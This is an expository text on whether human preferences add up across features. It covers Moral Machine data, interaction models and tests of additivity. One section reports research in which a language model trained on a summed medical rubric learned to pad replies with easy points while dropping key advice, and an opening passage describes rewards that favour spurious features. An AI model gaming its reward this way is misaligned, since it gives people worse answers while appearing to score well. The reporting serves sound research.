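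A test on random pairs would probably miss this too if most of the pizzas had only a few toppings. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same problem for AI systems. It treats a learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature that happened to earn approval in the training data. If the two are related differently once the system is in use, optimising the reward can favour outputs that have a lot of the spurious feature but are not acceptable. In one of the paper's examples, training on a reward that looked predictive lowers the true acceptance rate.

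The penalty described earlier, which keeps a system close to its original behaviour, can limit the damage because it stops the system from concentrating entirely on the highest-scoring options. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) analyses such a penalty for numerical rewards. If the best model in the class is wrong by at most ζ, the error adds a term of order Tζ² to the total loss over T rounds. The added loss per round is therefore of order ζ², which is much smaller than ζ when ζ is small. However, the guarantee assumes that ζ is known in advance. It also measures loss against an objective that includes the penalty, so it doesn't show that the system comes close to the best option available without the penalty.

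## How far human preferences depart from additivity

An additive model predicted 75.6% of the answers across 15 million moral decisions, and a neural network that could represent interactions predicted 76.8%. The average gap is small, but the additive model gets the majority answer wrong on some kinds of question. The gap is hard to interpret, because choices can look non-additive even when no individual's preferences contain an interaction.

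### Fifteen million choices about pedestrians

The Moral Machine is an online game in which the player decides which of two groups a self-driving car will kill. People in more than 200 countries made about 40 million decisions. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed the 15,226,477 decisions in which both groups were pedestrians.

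Their additive model has 22 parameters. Twenty are the values of character types, such as girls, old men, criminals and dogs. The other two are penalties, one for groups the car can save only by swerving and one for groups that are crossing illegally:

u(group) = Σ u_i n_i + λ₁ × swerve + λ₂ × illegal

Here n_i is the number of characters of type i, and a logistic link turns the difference between the two groups into a probability. The neural network received the same information, encoded as 42 numbers, and had about 3,500 parameters. The researchers trained both models on 80% of the dilemmas and tested them on the rest, so every test dilemma was a new combination.

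In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier analysis of 12.5 million decisions, the additive model did well on small samples and improved little with more data. The network started out worse but overtook it above about 100,000 decisions. By the crossover formula in the previous section, this crossover point corresponds to an error of about 0.4 in a typical utility difference.

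With all the data, the later analysis gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| Additive model with all 22 parameters | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts, such as "humans against animals" | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way conjunctions of contrasts, crossing and swerving | 76.4% |
| With three-way conjunctions | 76.8% |
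| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Table of the recorded answers to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row overestimates the ceiling because the table is scored on the same answers it was built from, so it also fits their noise. If ten people answered a dilemma by tossing a coin, the table would match 62% of their answers on average. The true ceiling therefore lies between 76.8% and 80.4%.

Interactions may not account for the whole 1.2-point gap. The additive model is linear in the number of characters, so a third girl adds as much as the first. It also gives a girl the same weight on the left and on the right, which the network doesn't have to do.

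Adding ordinary interactions helped very little. Agrawal and colleagues used a standard statistical method that started with all two-way and three-way interactions among the 22 features and repeatedly dropped those with weak evidence, but its accuracy never exceeded 75.9%. The contrasts worked better because a feature such as "humans against animals" depends on all 20 character counts at once.

### Large errors on particular dilemmas

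The additive model does worst when a person is crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal is crossing legally in the other lane. The earlier analysis gives five examples:

| Person against animal | Players who saved the person | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman against cat | 78% | 41% | 80% |
| Baby in a stroller against cat | 83% | 43% | 80% |
| Old woman against cat | 67% | 31% | 62% |
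| Male doctor against dog | 69% | 31% | 71% |
| Man against cat | 69% | 31% | 73% |

In the additive model, the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweigh the difference in value between a person and an animal. Giving every human a higher value would correct this, but it would also make each extra person count for more in dilemmas between two groups of humans. The final model of Agrawal and colleagues gives a man a weight of 0.34 and a dog 0.33, and adds a separate 1.03 for being on the human side of a choice between humans and animals. (Other terms also separate humans from animals, so these weights are only a rough guide.)

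In one such dilemma, with 2,541 answers, the additive model predicted that 70% of players would let the person die, but only 30% did. The model's estimate of the utility difference was off by 1.7, about four times the typical error. If 3% of all decisions involved a reversal this large, they would account for the 1.2-point gap in accuracy.

A large mismatch between the additive model and the data can also be a fluke. The largest came from a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 players apparently killed four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of players made that choice. The researchers therefore looked for cases where the additive model's predictions differed from those of the network, which had learned from all the similar dilemmas together.

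### Children who cross illegally

A more subtle interaction appears in choices between a child and an old person. Suppose we add an adult woman to both sides. In an additive model she cancels out, so the percentages should stay the same. These are the Moral Machine results when the car is heading towards the girl:

| The girl's side | Saved the girl, against an old woman | Saved the girl's side, with a woman added to both |
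|---|---|---|
| Crossing legally | 89% | 87% |
| No crossing signal | 84% | 81% |
| Crossing illegally | 66% | 53% |

The extra woman makes a large difference only when the girl's side is crossing illegally. The results are similar for boys and for cars heading the other way. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that players excuse a child for breaking the law, but not a group that includes an adult.

When the girl's side crossed legally and the old woman's side illegally, players saved the girl's side slightly less often if there was a second person on the old woman's side. A simpler explanation, a separate penalty for each person who crosses illegally, predicts that they would save the girl's side more often.

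The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment, recording their predictions before collecting the data. Online participants gave 489 answers to each dilemma. The researchers predicted that adding an adult would change the results in four comparisons, all with children crossing illegally, and make no difference in eight others. Three of the four predicted changes were statistically significant, as was a change in one of the other eight comparisons.

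However, the preprint is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Its text describes the same pattern as in the Moral Machine data, but its supplementary table shows participants saving illegally crossing children 5 to 8 percentage points more often when an adult was with them. If the table is right, the experiment contradicts the effect, but if the column headings were swapped, it confirms the effect at roughly half its original size. The significance tests show only that the percentages differ, not which is higher.

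Two other preregistered experiments are weaker evidence against additivity. In one, participants choosing between a human and a dog saved the human 11 to 28 percentage points less often when the human was a criminal. An additive model that gives criminals a low value would also predict this.

The other experiment concerned dilemmas without a crossing signal. In the original data, when the car was heading towards a man and saving him meant killing a woman, 19% of players saved him if there was no signal, whereas the average of the percentages for legal and illegal crossing was 39%. When the car was heading towards the woman, the corresponding figures were 51% and 50%. The researchers concluded that players give the benefit of the doubt only to people they value more.

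But an additive model can produce this pattern too. If legal crossing raises the log-odds and illegal crossing lowers them by the same amount, averaging the two probabilities pulls the result towards 50%. The pull is large when the no-signal figure is 19% and almost zero when it is 51%. With a shift of 2.5 in each direction, an additive calculation reproduces all eight averages in the original data to within two percentage points. Testing this explanation properly would require the separate figures for legal and illegal crossing. Additivity would still fail elsewhere, because the corresponding shift in choices between a child and an old person is only 0.7 to 0.9.

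### How much single-feature effects explain

Market researchers have long studied the same question with choice experiments, in which people choose between products described by a few features. *Stated Choice Methods* (2000), a textbook by Jordan Louviere, David Hensher and Joffre Swait, gives the rule of thumb that single-feature effects account for 70% to 90% of the explained variance, two-way interactions for 5% to 15%, and higher-order interactions for the rest.

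The Moral Machine results fit this range. The additive model achieved 86% of the network's reduction in log loss relative to a coin toss. It achieved 96% of the network's gain in accuracy, which is less sensitive to errors in utility.

A high share does not mean that people add up features, though. Suppose someone judges an option only by its worst feature, and each of two features has a score of 1, 2 or 3:

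| | Second feature: 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature: 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

This person doesn't add up feature scores, yet single-feature effects explain 74% of the variance in the table. A sum captures the general trend because higher scores never make an option worse, but it misses that improving one feature has no value while the other remains at 1.

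### Thresholds and vetoes

An additive model can represent a threshold on a single feature, as explained in the first section. It can also represent a veto to some extent. For example, if someone would never choose a kidney patient with two past crimes over one with fewer, the model can give two crimes a utility of −10.

The additive model fails when both patients have two crimes. The −10 cancels, so the model predicts the same choice as for two patients with no crimes. Someone who considers both patients ineligible might not care which one gets the kidney.

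Additivity also fails when an option must pass several thresholds at once. Bhatia and colleagues use a "target set" of acceptable scores to describe such requirements for self-driving cars. For example, a driving style might be acceptable only if at least 40% of people prefer it to the alternative on comfort and at least 40% prefer it on speed. A style that falls short on comfort is then unacceptable, however many people prefer it on speed.

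Players of the Moral Machine gave humans strong but not absolute priority over animals. In the five dilemmas above, between 17% and 33% of players saved the animal.

### Features that matter only in some pairs

People may also ignore features on which two options look alike. In the model of Bower and Balzano, a person compares two options using only the t features on which they differ most:

log-odds of choosing x over y = Σ w_k (x_k − y_k), summed over those t features

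If t includes every feature, this is the ordinary linear model. With a smaller t, choices can form a cycle. Suppose there are three features with equal weights, and the person looks only at the one with the largest difference:

| Option | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

B beats A on feature 1, C beats B on feature 2, and A beats C on feature 3. Someone who considered all the features would rank A first and C last.

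Bower and Balzano tested the model on judgements of which of two US legislative districts was more compact. For one set of three districts, everyone chose A over B and 67% chose B over C, but only 70% chose A over C. If each district had a fixed utility, the difference between A and C would be the sum of the other two differences, so people should choose A over C at least as often as A over B. This kind of inconsistency occurred in 17 of 48 sets of three. None of the 48 formed a cycle, and some of the inconsistencies may be due to chance, since there were only about 55 answers per pair.

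No utility function can explain such a pattern, so adding interactions to an additive model would not explain it either. After training on 5,150 comparisons, the salience model predicted people's rankings of larger sets of districts better than the linear model did in six of seven tests. In one test, its rank correlation with those rankings was 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the linear model. The salience model also beat a neural network that gave each district a fixed utility in the same six tests. On comparisons of shoes, however, the salience and linear models were within two percentage points of each other on all eight test sets.

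The contrasts in the Moral Machine model work similarly. "Humans against animals" affects a choice only when the two groups differ in that respect.

### Criteria that behave regularly only one at a time

Bhatia and colleagues give an example with two ways of driving a car. Policy A is comfortable, policy B is fast, and 60% of people prefer A to B. Policy R follows each half the time. If preferences averaged over such mixtures, R would beat A with probability ½ × 50% + ½ × 40% = 45%, and beat B with probability 55%. In the example, though, a majority prefers R to both.

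The averaging rule can hold for comfort and speed separately but fail for overall preference. R is acceptable on both criteria, while A is poor on speed and B is poor on comfort.

This rule concerns mixtures of policies, not sums of features, and additive preferences can produce the same result. Suppose each policy's utility is the sum of a value for comfort and a value for speed, where a low level of either feature is worth 0, a medium level 0.8 and a high level 1. Then A and B are each worth 1, and R, which is medium on both, is worth 1.6. The example rules out a linear model with one weight for each feature, but not an additive model.

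Bhatia and colleagues studied five driving policies using five criteria, including predictability and collision risk. Policy C won the overall comparisons and also won under all nine weighted sums of the criteria that the researchers tried. They then used two target sets to construct two mixed policies. In a second group of 41 people, 66% preferred one of the mixtures to C, but 71% preferred C to the other. The preference for the first mixture had a one-sided p-value of 0.03, which is weak evidence given that the researchers tested two mixtures.

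### Pooling people who disagree

An interaction can appear in combined data even if every person's preferences are exactly additive. Suppose one person has weights of 3 and 0 on two features and another has weights of 0 and 3. Each compares three options with a baseline that has neither feature:

| Option | Person 1 chooses it | Person 2 chooses it | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
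| First feature only | 95% | 50% | 73% | 0.98 |
| Second feature only | 50% | 95% | 73% | 0.98 |
| Both features | 95% | 95% | 95% | 3.00 |

An additive model of the pooled data would predict log-odds of 1.95 for the option with both features, but the actual value is 3.00, so the features seem to reinforce each other. They seem to because averaging the probabilities of people who disagree pulls the result towards 50%, and the two people disagree about each feature alone but agree in liking the option with both.

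Pooling can also create the opposite impression, that a second feature adds almost nothing once an option has the first. If one person has weights of 3 and 3 and the other doesn't care about either feature, the pooled log-odds are still 0.98 for each feature alone but only 1.09 for both.

The Moral Machine models fit a single set of weights to players from around the world, so pooling could explain part of the gap between the additive model and the network. But it can't explain the result about children in the original data. If everyone had additive preferences, adding the same adult to both sides would leave each person's choice probabilities, and therefore the average, unchanged.

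The kidney study avoids the problem by fitting a separate model to each person, but it had only a few hundred answers per person, and the network needed about 100,000 decisions to improve on the additive model of the Moral Machine data. Neither dataset can show how common small interactions are within individuals.

### Adding up scores for language-model replies

Developers of language models often judge replies with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "recommends calling an ambulance". They can add up the scores for each criterion or ask another language model for one overall score. Comparing the two methods tests whether a sum captures the quality of a reply, although in most of these experiments the final assessment also comes from a language model.

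In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on a similar number of science questions. They compared two ways of scoring replies against a rubric. The first was a weighted sum, in which an essential criterion counted 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. In the second, a judge read the same criteria and gave the reply an overall score from 1 to 10. Both methods improved on the original model, and the overall score gave the best results. The researchers describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. However, the overall score could also reflect qualities missing from the rubric, so its advantage may not come from interactions between criteria.

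*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) kept the medical criteria the same and changed only how the reward combined them. In the next table, "coverage" measures how well replies satisfy detailed criteria written for each question. "Appropriateness" measures whether they meet separate criteria that doctors agreed on and that were not used in training.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
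|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups of criteria that count only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With the weighted sum, the model learned to make up for missing the most important advice by adding easier points. The researchers could see this incentive before training. Mentioning one more rubric item, without any analysis, raised a reply's reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting its key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Neither changing the weights nor limiting the length of replies helped. Even the overall score recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness, so adding up the criteria was only part of the problem.

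Some criteria depend on others, but a simple sum scores each one separately. For example, a reply earns points for explaining why it recommends a certain dose even if the dose is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) replaces the sum with a graph of these dependencies, so that credit for one criterion can depend on whether the reply meets another.

Other results favour sums or show little difference. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points for writing tasks. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage, the weighted sum scored 62.9, against 61.1 for the paper's own method, which uses groups of criteria and vetoes. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the judge's verdicts on each criterion fixed and found no consistent benefit from weighting them or arranging them in a hierarchy. The alternatives it tested still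 aggregate scores without modelling specific dependencies, so the result is stronger evidence about the choice of weights than about interactions.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared language-model judges with human ones. On one essay question, four of five versions that scored the criteria separately agreed with people better than an overall score did, with rank correlations of up to 0.46 against 0.44. On a test of following instructions, separate scoring did much worse than overall scoring, at 0.17 against 0.54 for GPT-4o. The paper attributes this partly to a combination rule called Pareto dominance, which ranks one reply above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. That rule is much stricter than a sum, so the poor result is weak evidence against adding up scores.

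A sum can also fail because its parts are on different scales. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad replies more sharply on some criteria than on others. If meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises its score from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much in an equally weighted sum. Rescaling the scores fixes this without adding interactions.

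## Testing for interactions and allowing a few of them

A few hundred answers from one person are enough to estimate an interaction between two features specified in advance, but usually too few to discover which features interact. This limits both tests for additivity and models that relax it.

### Double cancellation

The simplest test is to pose the same choice in two settings. In an additive model, the chance of choosing a patient with one dependent over an otherwise identical patient with none is the same whether both would gain one decade or three. This holds for any link function, because the features the patients share cancel.

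Luce and Tukey's theory of additive conjoint measurement also uses double cancellation, a condition on trade-offs between features. Suppose one feature has levels a₁, a₂ and a₃ and another has levels b₁, b₂ and b₃.

- If (a₁, b₂) is at least as good as (a₂, b₁),
- and (a₂, b₃) is at least as good as (a₃, b₂),
- then (a₁, b₃) must be at least as good as (a₃, b₁).

To see why additivity requires this, write the first two statements as sums:

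f(a₁) + g(b₂) ≥ f(a₂) + g(b₁)
f(a₂) + g(b₃) ≥ f(a₃) + g(b₂)

Adding the first two inequalities puts f(a₂) and g(b₂) on both sides. Cancelling these terms leaves f(a₁) + g(b₃) ≥ f(a₃) + g(b₁), which is the third statement.

The utilities in this table violate the condition:

| | 1 decade | 2 decades | 3 decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dependents | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1 dependent | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 dependents | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

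This person values the second decade more than the first dependent (0.8 against 0.6) and the third decade more than the second dependent (2.0 against 1.8). But they value two dependents more than two extra decades (1.2 against 1.0). They always prefer a patient with more of either feature, so the order of levels within each feature doesn't reveal the problem.

Noisy answers make the test almost useless if each question is asked only once. The person in the table would give a contradictory set of three answers 26% of the time. Someone with the additive utilities from the first section, for whom these three questions are also near ties, would do so 25% of the time. The learner needs about 270 answers to one of the table's questions for the majority answer to be right with 95% confidence.

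Using the size of each preference is more efficient. With a logistic link, the log-odds in the third comparison should equal the sum of the log-odds in the first two. In the table, that sum is 0.4, but the log-odds in the third comparison are −0.2. With 270 answers per question, the gap of 0.6 is nearly three standard errors. However, a wrong link function can now look like an interaction.

Double cancellation also misses many interactions without noise. If more of each feature is always better, the nine patients in the table can be strictly ranked in 42 ways. A sum can reproduce 36 of these rankings, and only the other six violate double cancellation. Someone whose utility is the product of two positive factors always satisfies it, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with the same ranking. Larger grids need further conditions of the same kind.

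Fitting a model can be a better test than checking such conditions one by one. Barron generated data from known rules for combining three features. Numerical fitting identified the true rule better than direct tests of the conditions, contrary to what David Krantz and Amos Tversky had argued. Predictive ability was also a better guide to the true rule than closeness of fit.

### Holding out combinations

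Prediction tests usually hold out random pairs, which come from the same mix as the training data, so rare combinations have little effect on the result. If only 1% of comparisons include the tea with both milk and lemon, a model that gets all of them wrong loses one percentage point of accuracy.

A stricter test removes a whole combination from training. For example, nine of the 81 patients combine four drinks a day with two crimes, and they appear in 684 of the 3,240 pairs. The learner fits the additive model without those pairs and then predicts them. In 36 of them, both patients have the combination, so an interaction between drinking and crimes cancels out. The other 648, a fifth of all pairs, can reveal the interaction.

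A participant with 383 answers would supply about 77 useful test answers. If the combination shifts utility by a fixed amount, these answers estimate the shift with a standard error of at least 0.26, so only shifts above about 0.5 would be distinguishable from noise. Testing all 54 such combinations of two levels at the 5% significance level would also produce two or three false positives on average, even for a person with exactly additive preferences.

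The test can miss an interaction among three features if its effects average out over the nine patients, and it does not check combinations that stayed in the training data. A flexible model is a poor benchmark here because it was not trained on the combination either. Lippl and Stachenfeld showed that some flexible models use a sum to predict new combinations.

### A flexible model as the benchmark

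Flexible models are more useful for finding interactions among combinations that do appear in the data. Agrawal and colleagues call their version of this method scientific regret minimization. It has four steps:

1. Fit a simple model and a flexible one to the same answers.
2. List the questions on which their predictions differ most.
3. Look for what those questions have in common, and add a feature to the simple model that captures it.
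4. Refit the simple model and repeat.

The raw answers would be a worse guide in step 2 than a flexible model, which averages out some of their noise by learning from similar questions. If ten people answer a question on which opinion is evenly split, chance alone moves the recorded percentage by about 16 points. The largest mismatches with the raw answers would then mostly be flukes, like the one about the dog and three cats in the Moral Machine data.

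*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes two other uses of this idea. In one, a network trained on 82.8 million moves in the game 4-in-a-row showed systematic failures in a model of how people plan that had not been visible in the raw data alone. In the other, a network trained on about 13,000 choices between gambles captured regularities that none of the 21 existing theories had accounted for.

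In *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025), the language model Qwen3 does the third step. It receives the simple model's code and the data points that the simple model predicts badly, and it writes a revised model. The program runs this cycle five times. Qwen3 must state the number of free parameters in each revision, which makes it easier to see whether a better fit comes from a more complex model.

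The method can only find what the flexible model has learned. With a few hundred answers per person, the network in the first kidney study did no better than a linear model, so comparing the two would reveal little about any participant's interactions. A gap between two models may also come from a curved single-feature effect or from the flexible model's errors. A researcher should check the gap against new answers before treating it as an interaction.

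### Sums over groups of features

Once a researcher suspects an interaction, the model needs a way to represent it. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced generalized additive independence (GAI) in 1967, in which utility is a sum over groups of features:

u(x) = u₁(x in group 1) + … + u_m(x in group m)

The groups of features may overlap. If each group has one feature, the model is additive, and if a single group contains every feature, it is unrestricted. Braziunas and Boutilier argue that most realistic problems fall between these extremes.

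Suppose the groups for the patients are {dependents, life gained}, {drinks} and {crimes}. The model then has eight single-feature parameters and 2 × 2 = 4 interaction terms, or 12 parameters in total. Adding the group {life gained, drinks} brings the total to 16. Including every pair of features adds 24 terms to the original eight, for a total of 32.

When groups overlap, the numbers for a single group have no meaning on their own. A learner could add 5 to every entry for three decades in the table for {dependents, life gained} and subtract 5 from every such entry in the table for {life gained, drinks}. No patient's utility would change, but the order of entries within each table could. Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by choosing a reference level r for each feature. For three features with groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the utility is

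u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u(x₁, x₂, r₃) + u(r₁, x₂, x₃) − u(r₁, x₂, r₃)

This is the four-cell rule with the shared feature held fixed. It also shows that such a model can make predictions when features 1 and 3 have never occurred together in the data, as long as the features within each group have.

*On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) proves that if a model has only single-feature and two-way terms, and the order of levels within each feature never depends on the other features, its terms can be chosen so that none is negative and none decreases as a feature improves. If the better direction for each feature is known, a learner can therefore impose it on every term without excluding any valid model.

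GAI does not specify which features to group. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* (Bigot, Fargier and colleagues) proves that learning is possible in polynomial time if the learner knows a fixed limit on group size. *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2024) finds the groups from data. Its method splits utility into single-feature terms, two-way terms and so on, and looks for a solution in which most of these terms are zero. The remaining terms show which features interact.

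### Adding an interaction only when the answers require it

The θ-additive model of Gilbert and colleagues applies the same idea to yes/no features. It treats an option as the set A of features that it has, and θ is a list of sets of features that receive a weight:

u(A) = Σ v_S, summed over the sets S in θ that A contains

For the tea drinker, θ contains {milk}, {lemon} and {milk, lemon}, with weights 1, 1 and −3. Tea with both then has utility 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, as it should.

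The learner builds θ from the answers. Suppose the drinker prefers milk to plain, lemon to plain, and plain to both together. With single-feature weights only, these answers require

v_milk > 0
v_lemon > 0
0 > v_milk + v_lemon

which is impossible. A linear program detects the contradiction and identifies the answers responsible for it. The learner then looks for a set whose weight would resolve it, and here {milk, lemon} does. If several lists would work, the learner prefers the one whose largest set is smallest, and then the one with the fewest sets. Finding the smallest possible size for the largest set takes polynomial time, but finding the shortest list is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

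Even the simplest list usually fits the answers with many different weights, so the learner predicts a preference only if it holds for all the simplest lists and all the weights that fit. In the tea example, it predicts that the drinker prefers either milk alone or lemon alone to both together. It makes no prediction between milk and lemon, because the answers don't show which the drinker prefers.

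A method can look more accurate than it is if it declines to answer some questions. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, tested a method that can decline to answer on film ratings from 50 users, with eight genres as features. It made predictions for 60% of pairs and was correct on 76% of those. Linear regression made a prediction for every pair and was correct on 55%. But any prediction about two films with equal ratings counted as wrong. The paper's other figures imply that linear regression was right on about 90% of pairs with different ratings and that nearly 40% of pairs were ties. Much of the cautious method's advantage therefore came from not ranking tied films.

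In one simulation with five yes/no features, Gilbert and colleagues found that a learner that had to discover the interactions had nearly the same learning curve as one given the true θ. In related tests, the learner made fewer predictions each time it added an interaction, because more combinations of weights then fitted the answers.

These simulated users made no random errors, however. With real people, a single mistaken answer can create a contradiction, and the learner will add an interaction to explain it. The method would therefore need to allow for noise before anyone could use it on data like the kidney answers. Gilbert and colleagues list this as future work.

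### A feature that selects the additive model

Cousins and colleagues relax additivity by choosing a few context features, whose levels determine how the other features count. Their weaker condition, conditionally interactive compositionality, requires the rule for combining two changes to hold only when neither change involves a context feature. As with the original condition, the effects must add on the utility scale. The result is a decision tree with an additive model at the end of each branch.

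If dependents is the context feature, there are three additive models: one for patients with no dependents, one for those with one, and one for those with two. Each model has two free parameters for each of the other three features, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 parameters. Comparing patients with different numbers of dependents takes two more, for a total of 20. This is the same as adding every two-way interaction that involves dependents to the ordinary additive model. With two context features the total rises to 44, and with three the model is unrestricted.

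Cousins and colleagues allowed each real participant at most one context feature and chose it by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. This choice is noisy. If two models disagree on a tenth of 268 answers, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is as large as the conditional model's gain for the participant who seemed to value life gained only when a patient had no dependents.

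For that participant, a model's accuracy was a poor indicator of whether it had found the interaction. A decision tree found the interaction but predicted only 70% of answers, while a linear model that could not represent it predicted 76%.

### What each interaction costs

The earlier crossover calculation gives a rough price for each kind of model. Suppose that dependents and life gained interact as they seemed to for this participant, that no other features interact, and that the other utilities are the invented ones. The last column shows how many comparisons a model needs before it becomes more accurate than the additive model:

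| Model of the 81 patients | Free parameters | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 8 | – |
| Additive, plus the one interacting pair | 12 | 170 |
| One context feature (dependents) | 20 | 500 |
| All two-way interactions | 32 | 1,000 |
| Unrestricted | 80 | 3,000 |

With 383 answers, only the model that includes just the right interaction is worth using. But the figure of 170 comparisons applies only if the researcher already knows which pair interacts. If the learner has to find the four nonzero terms among the 72 possible interaction terms, the earlier bound for sparse weights suggests that it needs closer to the number of comparisons required for 4 × ln(72/4), or about 12, known terms. That raises the requirement to roughly 500 comparisons, although the constants in such bounds are uncertain.

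The features also have to appear together in the data. In 383 random pairs, any two levels of different features occur together in about 85 patient descriptions, any three in 28 and any four in nine or ten. Each added feature cuts the data for each term to about a third. If a combination never occurs, the data cannot determine its interaction term. A learner with a penalty on large weights will typically set the term to zero and so make the additive prediction, while a cautious learner will make no prediction.

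Automatic selection also works only if the list of candidates includes the right interactions. In the Moral Machine analysis, the features that helped most were ones the researchers devised after looking at the largest errors, rather than ordinary interactions.

Interactions also make a model harder to use. *Preference Elicitation and Generalized Additive Utility* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2006) says that the flexibility of GAI makes questioning much more complex. Interactions can also make it difficult to find the best option when there are too many to list. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) explains that learning algorithms can fit nonlinear utilities, but the software that searches for the best option often cannot handle them. Researchers working on such problems therefore still rely on linear models.
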